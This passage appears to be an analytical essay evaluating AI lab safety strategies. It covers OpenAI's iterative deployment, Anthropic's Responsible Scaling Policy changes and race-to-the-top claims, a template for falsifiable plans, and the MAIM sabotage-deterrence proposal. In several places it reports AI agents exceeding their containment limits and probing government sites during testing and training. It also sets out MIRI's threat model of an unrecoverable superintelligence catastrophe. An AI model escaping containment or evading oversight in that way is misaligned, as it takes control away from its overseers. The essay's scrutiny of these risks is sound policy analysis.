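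A trend can also be smooth and very steep. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives the personal views of one writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that forecasters call progress "continuous" when it follows the existing trend, even if that trend is extremely fast. OpenAI itself expected AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and to change it more than it has changed since the 1500s. Even if such a change were predictable, it could still be too fast to manage by trial and error.

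Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that several jumps have already happened. Plausible examples include GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first models trained to reason at length. He worries most that a safeguard may stop working at the same jump that makes its failure more dangerous. OpenAI's account of its long-running model gives this concern some support. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, while the new one kept trying, and tests designed for the earlier models did not capture the difference.

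In September OpenAI placed its Astra model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for any model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines this level as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Gradual progress could also have carried Astra past this threshold, so crossing it does not show that progress was sudden. OpenAI had some warning, because it had judged in early August that Astra might reach the level. But less than a month passed between the first suspicion and the formal finding, which left little time to prepare.

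The intervals between releases may shrink. OpenAI reported that its AI agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If AI shortens the time between models more than the time people need to understand them, people will learn less from each release before the next one arrives.

### Adaptation and competition

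OpenAI's argument about society is plausible, because people who have used a chatbot for three years are probably better prepared for a stronger one than people who have never seen one. But nobody can observe how ready the world of 2026 would have been if OpenAI had kept its earlier models private.

The company's recent statements suggest that it is less confident than it was. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give those who protect computer systems an advantage over those who attack them. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay about machines meaningfully smarter than people, its chief scientist recalls wondering in 2023 how to alert others to what was coming (Pachocki, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, sums up one of the essay's points as "No one is prepared for the consequences." Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman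 Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports a series of hacks in which attackers used AI or are suspected of using it. Suspected cases are poor evidence, and a better measure would compare how long defenders take to repair the flaws that a new model can find with how long it takes for a similar model to reach attackers.

OpenAI and its critics are partly arguing about different things when they argue about competition. OpenAI wrote that people saw the 2022 launch of ChatGPT as a danger or a chance to learn depending on whether they expected AI to advance in leaps. Mowshowitz replies that ChatGPT mainly served as a "starting gun". It brought a rush of money and attention to the whole industry and helped turn OpenAI into a product company, which would have happened whether or not progress was smooth. A release can also help rivals copy a model and get everyone into the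 habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready.

It is hard to weigh this against what OpenAI learned, because the two have no common unit and another company might have launched a similar chatbot a few months later. There is clearer evidence that competition makes lessons harder to act on. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and argued that without shared rules cautious companies fall behind (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI did pause, so competition has not made caution impossible, but a developer gains little from learning that it should stop if competition prevents it from stopping for long.

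### A strategy that gains from every failure

A supporter of iterative deployment can argue that the whole record is a success. On this view, OpenAI found each failure before it caused irreparable harm, stopped or withdrew the system, and repaired the safeguards, much as the theory predicts.

Any result seems to support the theory. If a release goes smoothly, that is taken to show that gradual release is safe, and if it goes badly, the company has learned something and the failure has "reinforced the value" of the method. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) reports that during the September pause OpenAI also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again. That was honest and probably correct, but it also means that another incident would count as something the company had foreseen.

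Discovering a failure and preventing the next one are different achievements, so both readings are too simple. OpenAI's record on discovery is good, and limited use should reveal new kinds of failure in new models. When a similar failure returns after repairs, however, it counts against the claim that lessons carry over. In 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded the limits meant to contain them on several occasions: during internal use, in the July test and in the September run. The circumstances differed each time, so the company can fairly argue that each failure taught it something new. But if it keeps making that argument indefinitely, it concedes that there are always more such failures to find.

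Counting incidents would be misleading because agents do far more work each month. Serious failures per thousand hours of agents' work, measured the same way before and after a repair, would be more informative. If that rate fell while the models grew stronger, lessons from earlier models would be carrying over to later ones.

OpenAI has a mixed record on the criteria for honest revision that distinguished the case of Admiral Lockwood's torpedoes from an expert's excuses. It does fairly well on cost, because the pauses and extra monitoring were expensive. It does less well on making new, dated predictions, and it has not specified what would make it abandon iterative deployment. Mowshowitz thinks the approach can be excellent, but only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop.

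The nearest thing to a rule for stopping is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risks, and to apply such safeguards during development as well once a model reaches "Critical". An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders may reject, and a board committee provides oversight. When Astra reached the Critical level, the company required stronger safeguards and kept preparing the model for release. This was consistent with the framework, which requires added safeguards at the threshold but lets the company judge how much is enough. The 30 November proposal has a similar gap. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

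### Errors that nobody can undo

The MIRI response argues that learning by trial is the wrong method when the first serious error could leave no chance to correct it. People can learn from a chatbot that flatters them because they are still there to fix it, but nobody would be left to learn from a superintelligence that caused human extinction.

OpenAI has no method for making a superintelligence reliably do what people intend, and the argument targets its hope that increasingly capable AI will help find one. An AI able to solve that problem might also be able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how far apart the thresholds for those two abilities are. "If OpenAI is wrong about those thresholds, then their strategy is lethal," the MIRI writer concludes. On this view, the developer must show beforehand that its system will not kill everyone, rather than leaving critics to prove that it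 will.

The essay also argues that there is evidence about AI that doesn't come from building it. The history of life suggests that more intelligent species gain a great advantage over others, and nobody needs to create a rival to humanity to test this. OpenAI warned in 2023 that its existing techniques depended on human supervision and would not work for systems much smarter than people. If that is right, success with weaker systems provides little evidence about the ones that matter most.

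Nothing that has happened so far tests this argument directly, because all of OpenAI's failures were recoverable. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that iterative deployment will keep working for much stronger systems and that it will work only until a failure is too large to undo. A run of recoverable failures in 2026 is likely on either view, perhaps 90 per cent on the optimistic one and 80 per cent on the other. Seeing such a run should raise the observer's confidence in the optimistic view only from 50 to 53 per cent.

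There is some evidence about whether warnings will continue. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the outside investigators of the break-in, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. These are judgements by people who studied the case closely, and they could prove too pessimistic.

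OpenAI's best reply is that it never assumed lessons would carry over automatically. In its 2025 statement, it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepted that some future systems might be too risky to release in the usual way. It could test these in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users, or release only the tools they produce. OpenAI also found failures that nobody had thought to test for when it used its long-running model internally, which is a good reason not to rely on theory alone.

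The reply is strong against anyone who would train powerful systems in secret and release them only after concluding from theory that they were safe. It is weaker against MIRI, which does not want companies to train such systems yet. The July and September incidents also happened before release, during testing and training, so restricting who may use a finished model would not have prevented either.

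OpenAI has since moved some way towards its critics. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier model before continuing this kind of training run. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold of capability. This puts more of the burden of proof on the developer, as the MIRI writer had asked, although OpenAI would keep building while it gathers the proof. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases, and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

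## The race to the top: Anthropic's record as evidence

OpenAI's strategy depends mainly on what the company learns from its own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on changing what its competitors do. Former OpenAI staff founded the company in 2021, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a *race to the top*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that Anthropic would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods and lead other companies to match it. He expected this to leave the world with less risk than if Anthropic did not exist. In the four-part form:

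*If Anthropic builds leading AI models with strict safeguards (X), then the whole industry will become safer (Y), because rivals that compete with it for staff and customers will copy those safeguards (M), provided that Anthropic stays near the front and does not speed up AI by more than it improves safety (C).*

The best-documented attempt to make this happen is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain dangerous ability, the company would have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it could not provide them, it would pause. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a third version without the promise to pause.

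### Four mechanisms and Anthropic's verdicts

In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had hoped the policy would work and judged each one.

| Mechanism | What Anthropic hoped | Its verdict in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal pressure | Staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model | It worked, and led to better filters against help with chemical and biological weapons |
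| Race to the top | Competitors would adopt similar policies, which might later shape laws | It worked: OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months", and some laws now require such policies |
| Consensus about risk | When a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act | It mostly failed, because nobody could tell for certain whether a model had crossed |
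| Later government action | Governments would help with safeguards too demanding for one company | Governments had moved slowly, especially in Washington |

Few companies publish an assessment like this, and two of the four verdicts are unfavourable. But Anthropic spelled out the four mechanisms in this form in the same post in which it judged them. In 2023 it had said it hoped for a race to the top, without specifying how many competitors should follow, by when, or how strict their policies should be, so in 2026 it was free to decide what counted as success.

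The evidence is strongest for pressure within Anthropic. The company turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of the policy, thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very like the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. This is an insider's guess about what would have happened otherwise, but it is more credible than most because Karnofsky was arguing at the time that much of the old policy had been a mistake.

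The same pressure could also distort the company's judgement. The next levels implied protecting models from theft by hostile states, which Anthropic did not expect to manage in time, so concluding that a model had reached them would have forced a pause. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that the models fell short, although he does not think anyone made an unreasonable call. The policy seems to have worked well when the target was hard but achievable, but an unreachable target gave the people measuring the danger an incentive to conclude that there was none.

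### Whether competitors copied Anthropic

Other developers did publish similar policies, but Anthropic's example was not the only possible reason.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy, and a week later METR (then called ARC Evals) publishes a general outline for such policies |
| October 2023 | Britain asks leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park, and OpenAI announces that it is writing a policy on severe risks |
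| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | At a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promise to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris |
| February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI publish frameworks (xAI's is a draft) around the time of the Paris summit |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such frameworks |

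"Within a few months" fairly describes OpenAI, which took three months, but is generous to Google DeepMind, which took eight. Google DeepMind published four days before the Seoul meeting, so the summit explains its timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does. The summits are an even stronger explanation for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which published when their summit deadline arrived, almost a year and a half after Anthropic's policy came out.

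The policies may also have had a common source. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and promote it to developers, so Anthropic may have been the first company to adopt a plan that others would have adopted anyway. However, these explanations overlap, because governments could ask for frameworks more easily once one existed, and Anthropic may have influenced its competitors through those requests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts 11 other companies with similar frameworks and reports that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced what the companies wrote, but weaker evidence about why they decided to write frameworks at all.

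Three kinds of evidence would help to separate the causes:

- **Statements by competitors.** An internal memo in which OpenAI's leaders decided to write a framework because Anthropic had one would be a smoking gun. Amodei offers something close to this. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. But he names neither the companies nor the practices, so nobody else can check.
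- **Copied wording.** Phrases that appear in Anthropic's policy but not in METR's outline would point to Anthropic. The obvious labels differ. Anthropic modelled its levels on the safety levels of biological laboratories, while OpenAI graded risks from low to critical. What the two policies share is the link between dangerous abilities and required safeguards, which is also in METR's outline.
- **Differences in strictness.** Companies competing on safety should try to match or exceed the strictest policy. Companies that only want to keep a promise to governments, or comply with a law, can stop at the minimum.

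Companies do not always publish a safety framework, even when others have set an example and they have promised to do so themselves. Mistral, a French developer, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, both signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a framework by June 2026.

Anthropic probably influenced the content of its competitors' policies and may have led OpenAI to act sooner. From 2024 onwards, governments probably did at least as much as Anthropic to spread such policies.

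### From documents to conduct

A published framework makes people safer only if the company acts on it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives some evidence about how companies act. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026.

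| Company | Published framework | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D | D+ | C− | F |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | D | F |
| Z.ai | No | D | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D− | D− | F |
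| DeepSeek | No | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No | Not rated | F | F | F |

If Anthropic were leading the industry to improve, its competitors' grades should rise towards its own. Of the eight companies with grades from both dates, only Meta improved. Grades fell for OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek, although OpenAI's drop is doubtful because its 2026 grade appears as C+ elsewhere in the same document. Meta's improvement does not clearly support Anthropic's theory, since the reviewers noticed that its attitude to risk changed after a leadership reshuffle.

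Half a year is a short period, and the reviewers relied mostly on what companies chose to disclose. The 2026 edition also added indicators on military use and serious incidents, which may have lowered some grades. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Still, the grades show no sign of a general race to the top in that period.

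There is some evidence that other companies have imitated Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic notes that others have adopted classifiers against biological weapons, and OpenAI turned on comparable protections in July 2025, two months after Anthropic. But OpenAI's models were reaching similar abilities at about the same time, and its own framework required safeguards at that point. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict enough for biologists to joke about them. He added that competitors sometimes use this to win customers, so in those cases competition was rewarding the laxer company.

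Imitation can also lower standards. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But in April 2025, OpenAI had already given itself room to relax its requirements if a competitor released a risky model. That was ten months before version 3, though six months after Anthropic had widened a similar exception in its own policy. Nobody has shown that OpenAI copied the exception. Still, if Anthropic wants credit for safeguards that appeared elsewhere soon after its own, it should consider whether its exceptions spread in the same way.

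### What version 3 dropped

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections. As Williams and Freund explain, it mainly changed its promises about stronger models. It dropped its commitment to pause and stopped specifying safeguards two levels ahead. It also turned its plan to protect models against theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic replaced the old promises with commitments to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals that it will grade in public. It had hoped other companies would follow its lead, and it now also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that prove more effective, if the costs are comparable.

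Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. Slower laboratory studies were inconclusive, and more powerful models had appeared by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. For this, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers the strongest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

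Anthropic had never promised to pause regardless of what its competitors did. The 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if others were lax, whereas under version 3 it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

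The change mattered within months. Version 3 sets a threshold for a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic had crossed this threshold by November. The old policy required its most demanding safeguards at roughly this level of ability, so if Cotra is right, Anthropic would by now have had to provide them, pause, or invoke the policy's exception. Under version 3, it has to pursue the goals in its own roadmap.

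### A lesson learned or a broken promise

Karnofsky thinks version 3 corrects design flaws. He argues that nobody understood the risks well enough in 2023 to make wise promises about models several generations away. He also thinks pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its competitors. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and preferred that it be honest about that. They still think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

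Critics care more about what people had relied on. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes an earlier exchange in which someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions "are very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Such assurances may have helped Anthropic recruit people worried about AI and quieten its critics. Mowshowitz adds that many people had earlier understood that Anthropic would not advance the frontier of AI abilities, which it later did.

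Both sides can be right. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

A company can break a promise for a good reason, so a broken promise does not by itself show that version 3 rescued a failing theory. Anthropic shows some signs of honest revision. It admitted that two mechanisms had disappointed, it announced the change before a threshold forced it to, and RAND's finding independently supported one of its reasons. By Lakatos's test, though, a revision should also predict something new that then happens. Karnofsky hopes that other companies will publish risk reports and roadmaps and feel pressure to make them good. Williams and Freund share the hope but fear that competitors will treat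 version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own promises and offer nothing in return. The institute's findings fit the fear better, although they cover little more than three months after the change.

Mowshowitz made a prediction that is easier to check. He expects Anthropic to keep releasing models almost regardless of the risk, and has promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at serious cost.

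### The route through governments

Some defenders reply that a voluntary pause was never the goal. Karnofsky says he always saw these policies partly as a testing ground for regulation, because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. This fits part of the record, as California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. But it sets a much lower standard than a pause, since a law that makes companies publish a plan does not oblige them to stop when the plan fails. Williams and Freund conclude that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for it.

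Anthropic's February assessment of governments soon looked too pessimistic. In April the company revealed Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In June Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" and that rules requiring only transparency were "not enough". According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he called for mandatory testing for several kinds of dangerous ability. That month the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a related model, Fable 5, within days of its release. Illinois has since required independent audits.

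This supports the hope that governments would act once the danger was plain, but not the idea that the policy's thresholds would make it plain, because a demonstration persuaded people when the thresholds had not. Hacking had never been a formal risk category in Anthropic's policy, only an ability under assessment, and version 3 removed that reference about six weeks before the company revealed Mythos. Anthropic had also cited the political climate as a reason for giving up its pause commitment, and that climate began to change within months.

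### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

Any benefit from the race to the top has to be weighed against the effect of adding another leading developer. Amodei writes that a company at the front can pull others upwards with more force, but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

Anthropic's delay of its first product is hard to weigh as evidence. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it did not want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up an advantage, but also that one company's restraint, which few people knew about, did little to restrain the others.

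Since then Anthropic has taken the lead, and Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that it is winning the race it warns about. If Anthropic had never existed, some of its researchers and investors would probably have gone to other developers, which would have made up for part of its missing work. But competitors have had to respond to its models, and it is hard to believe that this has had no effect on their pace.

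The requirement to stay at the front also weakens the strategy, because any developer that considers itself the most responsible can use it to justify going faster. Amodei partly answers this by saying that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company in second place. Anthropic could test this claim by accepting second place for a while.

By September, Amodei thought the pace itself had become dangerous, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he argued that companies must slow down so that safety work can keep up. One of his proposals was that developers give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps. If competitors admit evaluators on equally open terms, that will be better evidence of imitation than the 2023 frameworks, because it concerns what companies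 do. But the accord will again make it hard to tell Anthropic's influence from the government's.

### The November 2026 statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers, who include AI safety researchers, advocates of open models and people who want AI built as fast as possible, wrote, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists three charges made by the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organised the statement. The charges are that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

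Such different people are unlikely to share a standard of safety, and the statement does not define one. Anthropic can have the best grades in the industry and still be unsafe, since the best overall grade was a C+. The complaint that it "quietly" weakened its pledges is hard to reconcile with version 3, which it announced in a long post about what had gone wrong.

Amodei had answered much of this a month earlier, in a public reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had made nine criticisms, including of version 3, of heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and of a draft federal bill that would have overridden parts of state safety laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the reply, in which Amodei defended version 3 as necessary flexibility, called the spending ordinary business, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill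 better. He also listed nine decisions that had cost the company money but improved safety. These included supporting SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and withholding its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June.

These decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety before profit, which many of its critics doubt. They are much weaker evidence for the race to the top, because Anthropic made them all itself. To support the strategy, Amodei would also need to list costly decisions that competitors made because Anthropic had made them first.

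## How to state an AI plan so that it can fail

Anthropic first explained how it had expected its 2023 policy to work in the post where it judged the results. A planner can avoid this by filling in a form with eight entries before acting.

| Entry | What the planner writes down |
|---|---|
| Outcome | What will be true, by what date, and how anyone could tell |
| Action | Who will do what, and how much of it |
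| Mechanism | The steps by which the action should lead to the outcome |
| Intermediate effects | What people should see at each step, with dates |
| Conditions | What must hold that the action does not supply |
| Strongest rival explanation | What else could produce the same results |
| Result that would end the plan | An observation after which the planners will stop, not just revise |
| Judge | Who decides whether that has happened |

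The first five entries are the four-part form used for the student's exam, with dates added. The other three are included because people tend to explain away disappointing results, and the same people often grade the plan. Planners can draw on theories of failure for the seventh entry. Meiser describes writing such a theory as a structured *pre-mortem*, in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why.

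### Where the entries come from

The entries on conditions and intermediate effects draw most on *assumption-based planning*, which James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan and pick out the vulnerable ones that are also *load-bearing*, meaning that the plan would need major changes if they proved false. For each of these, they choose a *signpost*, an observable event that shows whether the assumption still holds. They also look for ways to protect the assumption and to prepare for its failure.

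OpenAI's training run of September 2026 depended on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Any traffic between the training computers and an outside address would have been a signpost that the assumption was failing. The company could have protected the assumption by cutting more network connections, and prepared for its failure by setting up a fast way to stop the run. The method's weakness is that people rarely list assumptions that seem obvious.

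*Preregistration* is the model for choosing in advance the outcome a plan will be judged by. Researchers publish their hypothesis, main measure and planned analysis before they collect data, so they can't later present whichever result looks best as the one they were after. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had begun registering these trials, only 2 of 25 did. Better standard care may also have contributed to the drop by making it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

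A *safety case* is an argument that a dangerous system is safe, which whoever runs the system must make and someone else must judge. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that operators in the North Sea submit safety cases to a regulator. People can still complete a safety case as a formality without finding the dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

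### The plan to sabotage a bid for AI dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan that works well as a testable claim, because it is mostly about how governments will react to one another. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They called the plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

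*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop weapons that overwhelm every rival, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones. Its rivals could not trust it to hold back, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system, so they would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. They could start by covertly disrupting the training of a model, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. A government that expects this will not try to gain sole control of a superintelligence.

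Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence needs upkeep. They want governments to discuss which projects would provoke an attack, agree on inspections, and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Filled in for MAIM, the form might look like this:

| Entry | MAIM |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Until at least 2030, no state makes a bid for sole control of superintelligence |
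| Action | The United States and China prepare to sabotage any such bid and make the threat known |
| Mechanism | Each expects the other to wreck its project before it pays off, so neither starts one |
| Intermediate effects | By the end of 2027, one of the two governments officially names a kind of AI project it would disrupt. By the end of 2028, the two agree on some form of inspection |
| Conditions | Each can detect a bid in time, can do lasting damage to it, and would rather risk war than be dominated |
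| Strongest rival explanation | Nobody makes a bid because AI advances gradually and never offers one state a decisive lead |
| Result that would end the plan | A government learns that its rival has begun fully automated AI research on a large scale, and six months later has neither threatened nor disrupted it |
| Judge | A panel with security clearances, half of it chosen by the plan's critics |

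The dates, the stopping rule and the judge are illustrations, but Hendrycks and colleagues could probably accept the two signposts, because both come from their own advice. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt wrote that the United States must make its position on rival projects clear, and that they expected MAIM to "become the default regime". The judges need security clearances because states try to hide sabotage.

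The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the proposal mixes a prediction of what states will do with advice about what they should do. A defender replied beneath their essay, agreeing that the paper could have been clearer. In this reply, the prediction is that states can cripple each other's AI projects and will have reason to, and the advice is to keep those projects vulnerable. Events could refute the prediction even if no one followed the advice.

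In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that the threat of attack might not deter anyone. A government would lose its programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope to avoid an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that MAIM "does not need to prevent ASI [artificial superintelligence] development" to be useful. Even a state determined to race would have to spend money protecting its project, might choose less risky methods, and would reveal its hostile intentions.

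These are real benefits, but counting them as success makes the plan much harder to refute. If nobody makes a bid, supporters can say the threat worked, and if somebody does, they can say it slowed and exposed the bid. The weaker claim is testable only if they specify how much delay is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja do limit the aim to holding off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to a more stable arrangement.

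### What a missing signpost would tell

Suppose that an official statement by the end of 2027 is 70 per cent likely if the theory behind MAIM is true and 30 per cent likely if it is false. An observer starts out 50 per cent confident in the theory, and no statement appears. Her confidence should now be:

(0.5 × 0.3) ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.30, or 30 per cent

If the statement had appeared, her confidence would have risen to 70 per cent. A supporter who started at 80 per cent should fall to 63 if it does not, and a sceptic who started at 20 should fall to about 10. They would still disagree, but both would have moved by an amount they had accepted beforehand.

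If the second signpost is equally informative and also fails to appear, the observer's estimate should drop from 30 per cent to about 16. That calculation treats the two signposts as independent, which they probably aren't. A government that has never thought seriously about sabotage will neither announce a limit nor negotiate inspections, so the second absence is weaker evidence than the first.

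A supporter might object in 2028 that governments make such threats in private. That could well be true, but then the chance of a public statement was never 70 per cent. If the chance was 40 per cent, the lack of a statement should lower the observer's confidence only from 50 to 46 per cent, and a statement would have raised it only to 57. Writing the figure down in advance stops people from using 70 when the statement appears and 40 when it doesn't.

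American and Chinese leaders have started talking about AI, but what they have agreed so far fits several theories. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In September, Presidents Trump and Xi also agreed that people should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

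These talks are weak evidence for MAIM because two governments worried only about accidents would hold similar talks. They would be stronger evidence if either side used them to name a project it would not tolerate.

### Detecting a bid and stopping it

Most published criticism of MAIM is about the conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven, including a limit that the other side cannot avoid crossing, a way to monitor it, and a threat that outweighs the prize. Hendrycks has proposed as a limit an *intelligence recursion*, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves very little time to react. AI's contribution to research also grows smoothly, so a rival may not be able to say which day a developer crossed the limit.

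In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that American spies might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. They might also miss a real advance, because better algorithms are harder to see than data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had cost much less than American ones.

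Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But the threat may have had nothing to do with that, as with other apparent successes of deterrence.

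Recent experience supports the critics on monitoring. METR could give only a wide range for how fast Anthropic was progressing in November 2026. A foreign government would probably be even less certain unless it had spies inside the company. More inspection would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to let states demand it. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to respond.

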